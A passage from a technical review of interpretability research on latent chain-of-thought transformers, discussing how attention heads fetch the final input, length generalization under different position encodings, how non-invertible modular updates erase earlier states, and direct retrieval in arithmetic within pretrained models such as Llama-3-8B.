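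Gupta and colleagues explain that the second experiment averaged the result over 64 rows, so no single position had enough influence on the result. The route within each row may not have changed. Adding test rows is also different from adding steps to a calculation. Liang and Pan always measure one answer at one position, which avoids this issue, but a weaker patching effect on larger problems could still reflect the measurement rather than a change of route.

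Gupta and colleagues compared the effect of ablating "Head 2" on two tasks. On $a \cdot b + c$, the effect was largest in the first of 18 layers. On a task with 50 columns, where the target was the square of their sum, it was largest near the end of the network. Heads in different layers normally have separate weights, so these would be two different heads with the same number, although Gupta and colleagues describe them as one head whose peak layer shifts. The first layer gives better evidence that the head carries over. Ablating Head 2 there changed the output by 0.076 standard deviations on the first task and 0.066 on the second. Head 0 in that layer had equally concentrated attention, but ablating it had almost no effect.

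### How a head could find the final input

Whether a head works on longer inputs depends on how it finds its target. With $L$ inputs, and counting the task token as position 1, the student's sequence has the final input at position $L+1$, [BoT] at $L+2$ and [Ans] at $L+10$. A head at [Ans] could find the final input in three ways:

- It could always attend to one absolute position. In a model trained only on problems with three inputs, position 4 would always be right.
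- It could attend to whatever is nine positions back. The number of latent thoughts is fixed, so this distance is the same at every length.
- It could find [BoT] and attend to the position just before it.

No single absolute position holds the final input at all the lengths Liang and Pan trained their models on. With 32 inputs, the final input is at position 33, but a problem with three inputs has only 13 positions up to [Ans].

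GPT-2-style models learn a separate code for each position, so a model has to learn that position 13 reads position 4, position 14 reads position 5, and so on. These learned pairs act like a distance rule within the training range.

The causal mask prevents the final input from attending to the [BoT] that follows it, so nothing at the input's own position marks it as the last one. To use the marker, [Ans] has to get the position of [BoT] from an earlier layer and step back by one, much as an iteration head does with [EoI]. A first-layer head can't do this. The two-hop knockouts suggest that [Ans] doesn't need to read [BoT] directly, since the second thought alone was enough for 97% accuracy, but [Ans] could still have gotten the marker's position from that thought.

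In the teacher's sequence, [Ans] comes after the written states, at position $2L+2$, so its distance from the final input is $L+1$ and grows with the task. If the model numbers positions consecutively in both roles, the position of [Ans] alone often doesn't determine where the final input is. At position 24, for example, [Ans] could end a student's sequence with 14 inputs, where the final input is at position 15, or a teacher's sequence with 11 inputs, where it is at position 12. So either one head serves both roles at every length by using something besides position, such as the markers, or the two roles need different heads. This is an inference from the layout that nobody has tested.

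### Which methods survive longer inputs

In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) tested the distance rule in a very small model whose single head had to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one. They trained it on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to 48. When the target was one place back, a model with learned position codes was perfect within the training range but got about 7% right beyond it, where guessing would give 5%.

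Training adjusts a position's code only when a sequence is long enough to reach that position. The codes for positions past the end of the longest training sequence therefore have nothing to do with the task, and the head keeps attending to positions that occurred in training. Singh and colleagues tried stretching the learned codes to cover longer sequences, but this didn't help.

A model with rotary position encoding did much better, falling only from 100% at length 12 to 83% at length 48. Rotary encoding turns each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. When the model compares them, only the difference between the two angles matters. In the notation used earlier, the score before scaling is

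$$r_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R_{j-i} W_K\, r_j,$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is a rotation set by the distance from position $i$ to position $j$. A rule such as "one place back" therefore means the same thing at any length.

Accuracy still falls because the softmax shares attention among more tokens. If each of the other $T-1$ tokens gets on average a fraction $\rho$ of the target's weight, the target's weight is

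$$\alpha_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{1 + (T-1)\rho} .$$

With $\rho = 0.02$, the target gets 77% of the attention in a sequence of 16 tokens and 52% in a sequence of 48. The head still attends most to the target in the longer sequence, but the other tokens together get a larger share.

Distance-based encoding doesn't always work. ALiBi, which favors nearby tokens, worked when the target was one place back, but accuracy was only 11% to 13% when the target was two places back. A head that relied on ALiBi alone would be unlikely to pick out an input nine places back.

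A growing distance, like the teacher's, is even harder. According to *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (Han and Chai, 2026), relative encodings let a head keep using a fixed distance on longer inputs, and absolute encodings let it keep using a fixed position, but neither handles a distance that grows. The theory covers a single head that uses only positions. A head that looks for a marker avoids the problem because it uses a token's content.

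There is some evidence that attending by content works better at new lengths. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) tell the two kinds apart by rearranging the tokens. A positional head keeps attending to the same place, while a symbolic head follows the token. They trained models on two similar puzzles, jumping back a given number of places and following matching letters. The models could solve the letter puzzle on much longer inputs.

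However, a head that recognizes [BoT] at any length must still find the position just before it, and with learned position codes this step can fail at positions not seen in training. In Liang and Pan's GPT-2-style model, none of the three methods is likely to be reliable far beyond the training range. With rotary encoding, the fixed distance of nine places in the student's sequence should be the easiest to extend.

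### A test with filler tokens

Inserting a meaningless token moves the final input without changing the calculation. Where the head attends afterwards depends on how it finds its target:

| How the head finds its target | Filler before the first input | Filler between the final input and [BoT] | Filler between [EoT] and [Ans] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | second-to-last input | final input | final input |
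| Nine places back | final input | filler | [BoT] |
| Just before [BoT] | final input | filler | final input |

Rearranging the inputs, as Urrutia and colleagues do, wouldn't distinguish these methods, because the last position and [BoT] both stay where they are. The filler before [Ans] is the most useful, because it changes only the distance.

Learned pairs of positions would behave like the distance rule in this table as long as [Ans] stays at positions seen in training. To tell the two apart, the experimenter could put enough filler before a short problem to push it past the length of the longest training sequence. The arithmetic would be no harder, because the problem would still need only two or three updates. If the head then stopped attending to the final input, the cause would be how it finds its target. An ordinary test on longer problems adds both positions and updates, so it can't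 show whether a failure comes from finding the target or from the harder arithmetic.

The filler could itself disrupt the model, which did not see it in training. Training with filler would avoid that but might teach the model a different method. If the model uses learned position codes, the experimenter can run a cleaner test without adding a token, by giving [Ans] the code of the next position and checking whether the head's attention moves from the final input to [BoT].

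### Attention at lengths beyond training

Nobody has reported such a test for a final-input head. Liang and Pan don't report how their models do beyond the training lengths, and Cabannes and colleagues tested only lengths they had trained on. Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Attend or Perish*. They worked out exactly which earlier tokens each step of an algorithm needs, then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and measured what share of its attention went to those tokens, combining all heads and layers.

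| Task | Accuracy, familiar → new inputs | Attention on needed tokens, familiar → new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 95.8% → 53.8% | 8.4% → 4.5% |
| Adding two numbers | 96.9% → 1.6% | 13.8% → 7.8% |
| Translating symbols with a given table | 100% → 0% | 16.7% → 3.8% |
| Tracking stored bits ("flip-flop") | 100% → 99.2% | 18.5% → 14.6% |

The new inputs were longer. For example, strings had 11 to 50 characters instead of 1 to 10. Attention to the needed tokens fell on every task. On the new strings, it was 4.6% when the model was right and 2.4% when it was wrong.

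Failing to attend to the right token could well cause errors like these, but the longest strings are probably both the hardest and the ones where attention spreads most thinly. The flip-flop task was an exception, since its rare errors came with more attention to the needed tokens (38.3%) than its correct answers did (19.5%), so attending to the right tokens isn't always enough. Spiegel and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can still answer correctly with scattered attention if the irrelevant tokens contribute little.

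Their results combine all heads, so a single head could keep finding its target while others drifted from theirs. The results give reason to expect trouble at new lengths, but they can't show whether a final-input head would be the part that fails.

### Transfer to another task

The best evidence that a head can keep its function on a new task comes from iteration heads. Cabannes and colleagues trained models on the polynomial task, with modulus 11 and up to 16 inputs, for 200 passes through the data, then switched them to parity. The models were reusing the iteration head within 30 more passes. They solved parity in fewer than 300 passes in total, compared with about 1,000 for models trained only on parity. These results are averages over 100 runs.

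Models trained only on parity learned it slowly, probably because parity has many possible solutions, such as counting the 1s, and training pulls the model between them. Starting with a task where order matters pushed the models towards one solution. They could then keep their way of fetching inputs and learn only a new update, as in the earlier switch from copying to parity.

Cai and colleagues found that the ability to handle longer inputs can transfer from one task to another. They trained six-layer models to add numbers of up to 16 digits, together with two simpler tasks on numbers of up to 32 digits. The simpler tasks were adding each pair of digits without carrying and marking where carries occur. The models then often added 32-digit numbers correctly, which models trained only on addition couldn't do. They still failed beyond 32 digits, and some of the five runs showed little transfer.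 Pairing addition with an unrelated task, copying the first number, didn't help.

When transfer was good, the two tasks usually depended on the same heads, as measured by the ablation tables described above. For tasks on strings of letters, this overlap in heads tracked transfer better than similarity between attention maps did. The evidence is a correlation over the course of training, so the shared heads may not have caused the transfer.

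Large language models reuse heads across a wider range of tasks. Dunefsky and colleagues built a detector from the output of the layer that contains the countdown heads and ran it on ordinary text. It responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, table cells and other text whose length the model had to infer from context. They also found that these heads represent length and position much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it predicts line breaks. But they selected the examples by hand and didn't ablate the heads on each of these tasks.

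A similar experiment with a final-input head could take a model trained on the polynomial task and retrain it on function composition. Both tasks need the last item at [Ans], but that item is a number in the polynomial task and a function in function composition. Freezing the query and key matrices would preserve how the head chooses where to read, while the value and output matrices could learn what to carry. If the model learned the new task faster than one with frozen random query and key matrices, the head's way of finding the final input would have transferred.

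## Why the model drops the early steps of long tasks

The final input goes directly to [Ans] at every length Liang and Pan tried, but on longer tasks the early bridge states can no longer be detected. Liang and Pan argue that many updates erase information about earlier states, so the model can safely drop them. This fits their accuracy figures well, but their other experiments suggest that erasure matters mainly because it makes the task easier to learn.

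### From every bridge state to none

In the three-hop task with modulus 50, the logit lens shows both bridge states, $s_2$ early in the latent thoughts and $s_3$ most clearly near [EoT]. From four hops on, Liang and Pan could reliably find only the last bridge state, $s_n$, or sometimes the last two. In a five-hop task, for example, $s_4$ appeared in the early thoughts and $s_5$ towards the end. At 31 hops, at least 28 of the 30 bridge states are missing. With modulus 41, which is prime, even the last bridge state is missing.

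In some three-hop runs, only $s_3$ appeared in the thoughts. Liang and Pan say that most of the random seeds and small architectures they tried showed both states, but they give no counts.

A larger CODI model can also hold two intermediate results in order. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues trained one from Llama 3.2 1B and gave it three-step word problems. The first intermediate result appeared in the third latent vector and the second in the fifth. Accuracy didn't change when they replaced either vector with an average from other problems with the same intermediate result, but it fell when the average came from problems with different results. Like Liang and Pan's three-hop task, these problems have only two intermediate results, so they don't show what happens on longer problems.

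In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) searched the latent thoughts of CODI and Coconut for complete solutions to school math problems of one to eight steps. They took the ten most likely tokens at each thought and worked backwards from the answer, looking for the numbers each step needs. For correctly answered problems, they found a complete expected solution up to 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. With ten candidates per thought, some of these matches could be chance, but the result suggests that latent-thought models don't always drop early steps.

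On similar problems, Aswal and colleagues checked whether each thought matched the written step in the same position. The match got much worse for later steps, in both the latent-thought models and the controls. This is nearly the opposite of the polynomial task, where the late states remain.

### How an update erases the past

Multiplying two states $s$ and $s'$ by the same input $x$ modulo $m$ gives the same result exactly when $m$ divides $(s-s')x$. This happens when $s$ and $s'$ differ by a multiple of $m/d$, where $d = \gcd(x, m)$ is the largest number that divides both $x$ and $m$. So the update merges the states in groups of $d$, and no later step can separate them. Liang and Pan call this a contraction.

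In the running example, 12 and 50 share the factor 2, so the update that uses 12 sends pairs of states to the same result. Starting from 32 instead of 7, for example, would also give the bridge state 35. The update that uses 9 sends different states to different results, because 9 and 50 share no factor, so the bridge state can be worked out from the answer.

Two contractions can erase everything. If the inputs 10 and 5 come one after the other, any earlier state $s$ becomes

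$$(10s + 1)\cdot 5 + 1 = 50s + 6 \equiv 6 \pmod{50}.$$

A model given 10 and then 5 can continue from 6 without calculating anything before them. This never happens with a prime modulus, because no input from 1 to $m-1$ shares a factor with $m$, so every update just rearranges the states.

Let $u$ be the share of inputs that erase nothing. For modulus 50, these are the numbers from 1 to 49 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. There are 20 of them, so $u = 20/49$, or about 0.41. The inputs are independent, so the chance that the last $k$ updates all erase nothing is

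$$\Pr(\text{no contraction in the last } k \text{ updates}) = u^k .$$

This chance is 17% for two updates, 7% for three and 1% for five. For a prime modulus, $u = 1$ and the chance is always 100%. Liang and Pan conclude that with a composite modulus, the answer depends mostly on a reduced summary of the early inputs and on the last few updates. The model would therefore benefit from concentrating on the last bridge states.

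However, a recent contraction doesn't mean that the model can ignore everything before it. An input of 12 erases only whether the state was odd or even, which leaves 25 possibilities. To see when an early state stops mattering altogether, write the final state $s_T$ in terms of the state $k$ updates earlier:

$$s_T = s_{T-k}\,\big(x_{T-k+1}\cdots x_T\big) + (\text{terms without } s_{T-k}) \pmod m .$$

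The early state stops affecting the result when the product in brackets is a multiple of $m$. For $m = 50$, this takes an average of 10.4 updates, counting back from the end, so the early inputs matter for longer than we would expect from $u^k$.

### Testing the theory on ten moduli

Liang and Pan trained models for every modulus from 41 to 50, with up to 32 inputs, and averaged accuracy over all lengths. The table compares their results with three measures of erasure. Liang and Pan define $u$ but don't compare it with the accuracies. They don't calculate the other two measures, which follow from counting the inputs. One is the mean number of bits an update erases,

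$$B(m) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{x=1}^{m-1} \log_2 \gcd(x,m),$$

where merging states in pairs erases one bit and merging them in fours erases two. The other is the mean number of updates, counted back from the end of a sufficiently long task, until the earlier state drops out.

| Modulus | $u$ | Bits erased per update | Updates until the earlier state drops out | Latent thoughts | No steps | Written steps |
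|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.34 | 1.38 | 6.0 | 91.1% | 45.6% | 100% |
| 45 | 0.55 | 1.07 | 7.8 | 67.1% | 39.9% | 100% |
| 42 | 0.29 | 1.33 | 9.1 | 66.4% | 35.7% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 10.4 | 44.0% | 25.8% | 100% |
| 44 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 14.8 | 34.2% | 18.4% | 97.3% |
| 49 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 16.0 | 20.0% | 8.5% | 100% |
| 46 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 45.1 | 16.7% | 5.9% | 93.6% |
| 41 | 1 | 0 | never | 8.7% | 5.4% | 100% |
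| 43 | 1 | 0 | never | 8.6% | 5.3% | 28.7% |
| 47 | 1 | 0 | never | 8.3% | 2.1% | 90.9% |

The three primes have the lowest latent-thought accuracies, as the theory predicts. But $u$ alone doesn't rank the composite moduli correctly. Modulus 45 has the second-highest accuracy even though more than half its inputs erase nothing, because each of its contractions merges at least three states.

Ranking the moduli by mean bits erased comes much closer to their order by accuracy. Only two neighboring pairs are out of order, and one of them, 45 and 42, differs very little in accuracy. The other pair is 46 and 49, which are out of order because the average doesn't account for inputs that erase the same information repeatedly. With modulus 46, almost half the inputs are even, but they erase only whether the state is odd or even. The rest of the state survives until the input is 23, which happens once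 in 45 inputs. With modulus 49, one input in eight is a multiple of 7, and any two of those together erase the whole state.

The time until the earlier state drops out takes this into account, and it puts all seven composite moduli in the right order. The perfect fit is somewhat suspicious because this was the third measure tried. There are only seven composite moduli, and the table gives one accuracy for each without showing how much it would vary between runs. A test on other moduli, such as 51 to 60, would be more convincing.

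The models that answer without any steps have much lower accuracy, but the order of difficulty of the ten moduli is exactly the same for them as for the latent-thought models. So whatever makes some moduli harder isn't specific to latent thoughts.

The written-step results are a reason not to attribute every difference to erasure. A model that writes its steps has to perform only one update at a time, so losing old information should matter little. It still scored only 28.7% at modulus 43, after scoring 100% at 41. Something must have gone wrong in training there, and the same could have happened in some of the latent-thought runs.

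### Memory or learning

A model that works step by step only has to store the current state, which already summarizes the history, so a prime modulus doesn't require it to store every earlier input. With modulus 41, the state is one of 41 values however many inputs came before, which is slightly less to store than with modulus 50. Reversible updates mean the model can't ignore earlier inputs, but they don't add to what a step-by-step model must store.

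Other models can carry a reversible state through many steps. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with half a billion parameters to update a short thought as it read the input. They tested it on parity, where every flip is reversible. After training on at most 10 flips, it solved 98.4% of problems with 10 to 100 flips, compared with 54.7% for a model that answered immediately. Unlike CODI's thoughts, each of these thoughts was trained to match a correct written state, and parity has only two states. Still, the result shows that a model that feeds its thoughts back in can learn reversible updates.

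CODI's prime-modulus models seem to fail long before memory could be a problem, apparently because they never learned to do two updates in a row. If a model solved every problem with one or two inputs and guessed the rest, its average over the 32 lengths would be 8.5% for modulus 41, 8.4% for 43 and 8.2% for 47. The actual averages are close, at 8.7%, 8.6% and 8.3%. This comparison assumes that every length counts equally, but the result also fits the absence of a bridge state at two hops.

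A better explanation may be that partial progress raises accuracy when the modulus is composite. Suppose a model handles only the last $k$ updates of a long problem and guesses the state before them. With modulus 50, it would be right about 6% of the time for $k = 1$, 12% for $k = 2$ and 20% for $k = 3$, because contractions narrow down the possible answers. With modulus 41, it would be right 2.4% of the time until it handled every update. A model trained with modulus 41 can still learn from the shorter problems in the training mix, but it can learn almost nothing from the long ones.

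Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, proved a related result about parity in a simplified transformer with one attention layer. When the answer depends on $r$ inputs jointly and on no smaller group of them, the part of the training signal that identifies the relevant inputs shrinks in proportion to $N^{-r}$, where $N$ is the length of the context. The number of examples needed grows roughly as $N^{2(r-1)}$, which is the square of the length for two inputs and the sixth power for four. Written steps avoid this by breaking the problem into pairs. The polynomial task with a prime modulus resembles parity in that all the inputs matter jointly, but the theorem doesn't cover Liang and Pan's three-layer model.

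The same guessing calculation gives a rough estimate of how many updates each model handles. CODI's average for modulus 50 matches a model that gets the last four or five updates right, and its average for modulus 48 matches one that gets the last seven or eight right. For the primes, the estimate is one update. The models therefore seem to handle more updates when each one erases more. These estimates should be about equal if erasure only made old inputs irrelevant, so the difference suggests that erasure also helps the models learn the task.

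Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, offer another explanation for weak calculation in latent-thought models. They argue that errors build up from step to step when the thoughts don't commit firmly to one value. Contractions could help with this too, because an error disappears when an update merges the wrong state with the right one. This error correction would also favor the moduli that erase the most.

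The distinction between erasing and reversible updates applies to other tasks too. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) builds on a theorem that any task with a finite set of states can be broken into simple parts, some that overwrite a value and some that are reversible. In its tests, leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models do well when updates only overwrite values. Their accuracy drops sharply on long tasks when an update calculates a new value from the old one, as in "x = x + 5", or swaps two variables. This classification, though, puts the polynomial task at the same level for modulus 41 and modulus 50, because both include reversible updates. The two versions differ in how often an erasing update occurs.

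### Changing the share of reversible functions

Liang and Pan used function composition to separate erasure from the peculiarities of arithmetic. They varied the share of the eight functions that were reversible from 0% to 100%, on tasks of up to nine hops. Since there are only eight functions, a nominal 80% means six reversible ones. Each of the other functions has between 1 and 49 possible outputs, so it merges at least two of the 50 states.

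| Hops | No reversible functions | Some reversible functions | All functions reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | all bridge states | all bridge states | all bridge states |
| 5 | all bridge states | only late ones | no clear sequence |
| 7 and 9 | only the last one | only the last one | not even the last one |

The longer tasks support the theory because the last bridge state disappears only when no function erases anything. They also show that the difference between prime and composite moduli isn't specific to multiplication.

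The five-hop results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the model drops early states because the answer depends little on them. All the bridge states remain in only one five-hop setting, where every function merges states and early information therefore matters least. When some of the functions are reversible, the early states have more influence on the answer, yet they disappear.

The results make more sense if erasure makes the task easier. The model forms every bridge state on easy tasks, only the last on harder ones, and none on the hardest. Liang and Pan describe a trade-off between task difficulty and model capacity, with no fixed length at which the change occurs.

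Reversibility isn't the only source of difficulty either. CODI formed every bridge state on four-hop problems with only reversible functions, but none on two-hop problems with modulus 41. One likely reason is that the four-hop problems have only 400 cases to learn (eight functions on 50 states), while the polynomial update with modulus 41 has 1,640. The number of cases can't explain the differences between moduli, though, because modulus 48 has more cases than modulus 41 and is much easier.

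Liang and Pan don't report accuracy on function composition, so a missing bridge state could mean that the model solves the task another way or that it doesn't solve it at all. The eight functions also stay the same throughout an experiment, and a function with 49 possible outputs erases almost no information about its input. Repeating the experiment with several sets of functions would show how much the results depend on which functions were drawn.

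### More thoughts, more layers and fewer losses

Having only six latent thoughts doesn't seem to be why the model drops early states. Liang and Pan tried 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 20 thoughts on the 31-hop task with modulus 50, and the result was mostly the same each time, with the last bridge state readable and sometimes the one before it. A five-hop task supports the same conclusion, because it has only four bridge states to fit into six thoughts.

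Liang and Pan also varied the size of the network, from two to seven layers with two, four or eight heads per layer, and again found mostly the late states. They don't report how accuracy changed, so a larger model may have solved more problems without showing more of its steps.

Training the network to write out its steps did matter. The late bridge states disappeared without the teacher's training but survived when Liang and Pan removed only the term that matches the student to the teacher. Because the teacher and student share weights, learning to write the states probably teaches the network to represent them, and the student can then use those representations.

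Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found a possible reason why training on final answers alone isn't enough. They trained GPT-2 on school math with six latent thoughts, supervising only the final answer, and it did no better than a model without thoughts. The gradient, which determines how training changes the model, was strong at the first thought and weak at the other five. Training the thoughts to predict the next written steps greatly improved performance.

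CODI gets more guidance than that, but none of its training terms specifies what each thought should contain. Extra thoughts may therefore add positions that training hardly shapes. One could test this on the polynomial task by training each thought to predict a particular bridge state. If a five-hop model then kept all four states and became more accurate, lack of guidance would explain the dropped steps better than lack of room.

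### What a partial rollout could be

The last bridge state is the result of all the earlier updates. If the model has the right $s_{31}$ on a 31-hop task, it must have processed the first 31 inputs in some way, unless contractions erased their effect. So a partial rollout shows which state the model reached, but not how it computed that state.

The model might use a heuristic, such as guessing a state a few updates back and calculating from there. This gives the right answer whenever the inputs after that point erase the difference between the guessed state and the true one, and otherwise only by luck. With such a heuristic, one would expect accuracy to fall with length and to depend on how much each update erases. But restoring latent thoughts recovers some accuracy even after a change to an early input, so the model doesn't ignore early inputs altogether.

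The model could also be compressing the calculation legitimately. If the next input is 10, only the current state's remainder after division by 5 matters. A model that kept just this remainder would always get the right answer, but a probe for the full state would be right only about 10% of the time, because ten states share each remainder. Merging updates is another exact method, which the models trained by Li and colleagues seem to use. Three layers are enough to merge eight updates, and a model that merges them never has to form the early states.

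Finally, the early states could be present in a form the tools don't detect. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) studies sequences with nearly the same rule, in which each number is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant, modulo $m$. When $m$ was composite, the trained transformers represented each number by its remainders modulo the factors of $m$. With modulus 50, that would mean separate codes for the remainders modulo 2 and 25.

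The logit lens could easily miss such codes, because it tests for the token of the whole number. Liang and Pan's linear probes should do better, since they can combine the evidence from both remainders, but they too would mostly fail if only one remainder was present. Separate probes for the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 25 could therefore reveal a partly preserved state. If the model keeps only the necessary information, a remainder should be present exactly when the later inputs make it relevant. Probes for merged updates should target the multiplier and the constant of the combined rule, such as 8 and 10 for the inputs 12 and 9.

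The probes also cover only solved problems. On long tasks, these may be mostly problems in which contractions happened to erase the early inputs. The early states would then be missing because solving those problems didn't require them.

### Accuracy by distance from the last contraction

Accuracy averaged over all problems can't separate these possibilities. A better test, which could be run on the existing models, would group problems of one fixed length by the number of updates since the last contraction. A model that works through every step performs the same number of updates in each group, so it should do about equally well in all of them, whereas a model that relies on erasure should do worse as more updates follow the last contraction.

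For modulus 50, a random sample contains few of the most useful problems. The last update is a contraction in 59% of cases, and only about 57 problems in 5,000 end with five or more updates that erase nothing, so the experimenter would have to construct such problems. They shouldn't be too extreme, because a model that has almost never seen a long run of reversible updates might fail just from unfamiliarity.

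The answer is also easier to guess in some groups than in others, since a final input such as 25 leaves only two possible answers. Accuracy should therefore be compared with that of the best guess based only on the inputs from the last contraction onward.

A stricter version would count the updates since the early state dropped out completely, as it does after 10 and 5. If it dropped out four updates before the end, a model that makes full use of this should do about as well on a 31-hop problem as on a short problem with the same last inputs. If the early state never drops out, the model must use the first input to be sure of the answer. Good accuracy on those problems would be strong evidence that the model carries out the whole calculation, even though the probes detect only the last one or two states.

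## Direct retrieval in pretrained language models

Liang and Pan's model was trained only on synthetic tasks, with a special token marking where the answer goes. Language models trained on ordinary text have no such token, so their answer position is the last position in the prompt. Several of them still fetch inputs directly to that position. In arithmetic, they do most of the calculation after fetching the inputs. In puzzles about objects in boxes, they do some of the computation before, because they have to determine which object to fetch. The models in these studies came out between 2019 and 2025 and have at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's frontier models.

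### Mental arithmetic in Llama 3

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked how little communication between positions a model needs to answer problems such as 42 + 20 − 15 in a single token. They restricted their main model, Meta's 32-layer Llama-3-8B (2024), in three stages.

In the first 15 layers, no position receives anything specific to the problem from another position. Blocking attention would achieve this, but it would also remove general context, such as the fact that the text is a sum. So the researchers ran the model on many problems with the same token at a given position and random numbers elsewhere, and used the average vector:

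$$\tilde r_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_i \mid \text{same token at } i,\ \text{other numbers random} \,\right]$$

At the position of the 20, this average still reflects that 20 is the second number in a calculation, but it contains no information about the 42. The method is called context-aware mean ablation.

In the next two layers, the last position can attend to every earlier position, while the others can attend only to themselves and the first token. In the remaining 15 layers, the last position can also attend only to itself and the first token. Information about the numbers can therefore reach the last position only in those two layers, and the model can combine the numbers only at that position.

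The table gives the full model's accuracy and the share of its correct answers that the restricted model also got right.

| Problem | Full model's accuracy | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| A − B | 89.9% | 98.7% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% |
| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 88.7% |

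The restricted model did badly on A − B + C, but so did the unrestricted model. Llama-3.1-8B (2024) solves 97.7% of these problems and keeps 96.7% of its correct answers under the same restrictions.

The two transfer layers also matter in the unrestricted model. When Mamidanna and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the rest of the problem in the 16th layer alone, accuracy fell sharply on every task. Doing the same in the 17th layer hurt accuracy on all but two tasks.

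Few of the 64 heads in these layers are necessary. On A + B + C, the full model kept 98.8% accuracy after the 59 least important heads were removed. Among the important heads, one attends mainly to the first number, one to the second and one to the third. The head that attends to the third number is the closest to a final-input head in these studies. With 59 other heads already removed, removing this one cut accuracy on A + B − C from 88.0% to 57.8%.

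The restrictions also let that head carry only the third number, not a running total, because the third number's position has no information about the first two. The full model might still work out A + B at an earlier position, but the experiment shows that this step isn't necessary.

Late fusion therefore also occurs outside latent reasoning. Llama can do the whole sum at the answer position, whereas Liang and Pan found that CODI performs only the last update there. Mamidanna and colleagues suspect that next-token training does little to encourage the model to compute partial results at earlier positions. Another likely reason is that later tokens can make a partial result useless. In "2 + 3 × 3", for example, the sum of 2 and 3 isn't needed. The causal mask hides the multiplication sign from the positions before it, and only the last position has access to the whole problem.

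The restricted model still works on phrases such as "The sum of 3 and 4 is", but it keeps at most 2% of the correct answers on short Python programs or word problems about cookies, so those problems must need more communication between positions. The method also requires each number to be a single token. Two older models, Pythia-6.9B (2023) and GPT-J-6B (2021), needed seven or eight transfer layers and kept only 44% to 79% of their correct answers on two-number problems.

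The result also depends heavily on the averaging. Replacing it with any of four simpler methods, including blocking attention, left no correct answers. Mamidanna and colleagues attribute these failures to unnatural vectors and missing context.

### When attention is no longer needed

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found a similar boundary in Llama-3-8B with a different method. The model had to add two numbers of up to three digits and output the sum as one token. Yan copied parts of the residual stream from one problem into another after each layer. Up to layer 16, copying every position except the last transferred the other problem's answer about 99% of the time, while copying only the last position never did. From layer 17 on, copying the last position always transferred the answer, and copying the others almost never did.

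Yan then removed the output of every attention block from a given layer to the end, using only problems the model normally solves.

| Layers without attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 18 to 32 | at least 99.9% |
| 17 to 32 | about 0% |

Yan sometimes puts the boundary at layer 16, but these figures show that the model still needs attention in layer 17. If Yan counts layers from 1, as the setup states, layer 17 is the second of Mamidanna and colleagues' two transfer layers. The appendix seems to count from 0, so the match could be off by one layer.

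After that layer, the feed-forward blocks finish the calculation with what is already at the last position. Yan could change individual digits of the result there. For example, shifting the vector from "tens digit 2" to "tens digit 5" turned 423 into 453. This worked when the shift was learned from sums with the same hundreds digit. Shifts learned from sums with a different hundreds digit usually failed, but most worked after a suitable rotation. The representation of a digit therefore depends on the neighboring digits in a regular way. But adding two numbers involves no bridge state, so these experiments can't show whether the model works through several steps.

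### Looking for the intermediate result

Problems with three numbers have an intermediate result. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2-3B (2024) expressions such as 2 + 3 × 3 and used the logit lens to search for the intermediate result, in this case 9. In 63.6% of 4,401 correctly solved problems, the intermediate result became the model's top candidate between layers 16 and 27. It always reached the top after a feed-forward block, not an attention block.

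This is consistent with a model that fetches the numbers with attention and then calculates in two steps. However, the intermediate result sometimes equals a number in the problem, as in 2 + 3 × 1, where 3 × 1 = 3. Finding the intermediate result also doesn't show that the model uses it.

Failing to find a number is even weaker evidence. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) studied GPT-NeoX-20B (2022), which solved at most 12% of their three-number problems. In 62% of these problems, the logit lens showed them no more than one of the numbers at the last position, and they suggest that the model fails because too little information arrives there. But they also usually found only one number in two-number sums, which the model solves well. The other number must have arrived in a form that the logit lens doesn't show.

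Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, used interventions that don't depend on reading a number. The model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B (2024), and the problems had two steps, like these:

| Problem | Value of b | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| a = 3 + b; b = 4 + 1 | 5 | 8 |
| a = 2 + b; b = 4 + 2 | 6 | 8 |

Five tokens separate the last number from the answer position. Merin copied all of the model's activations at those five positions, in every layer, from the second problem into the first. If these activations carried the second problem's b, the first problem's answer would become 3 + 6 = 9, which is wrong for both problems. This kind of answer appeared in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. It appeared in 88% to 90% when Merin instead copied the activations at the position of a number that differed between the two equations for b.

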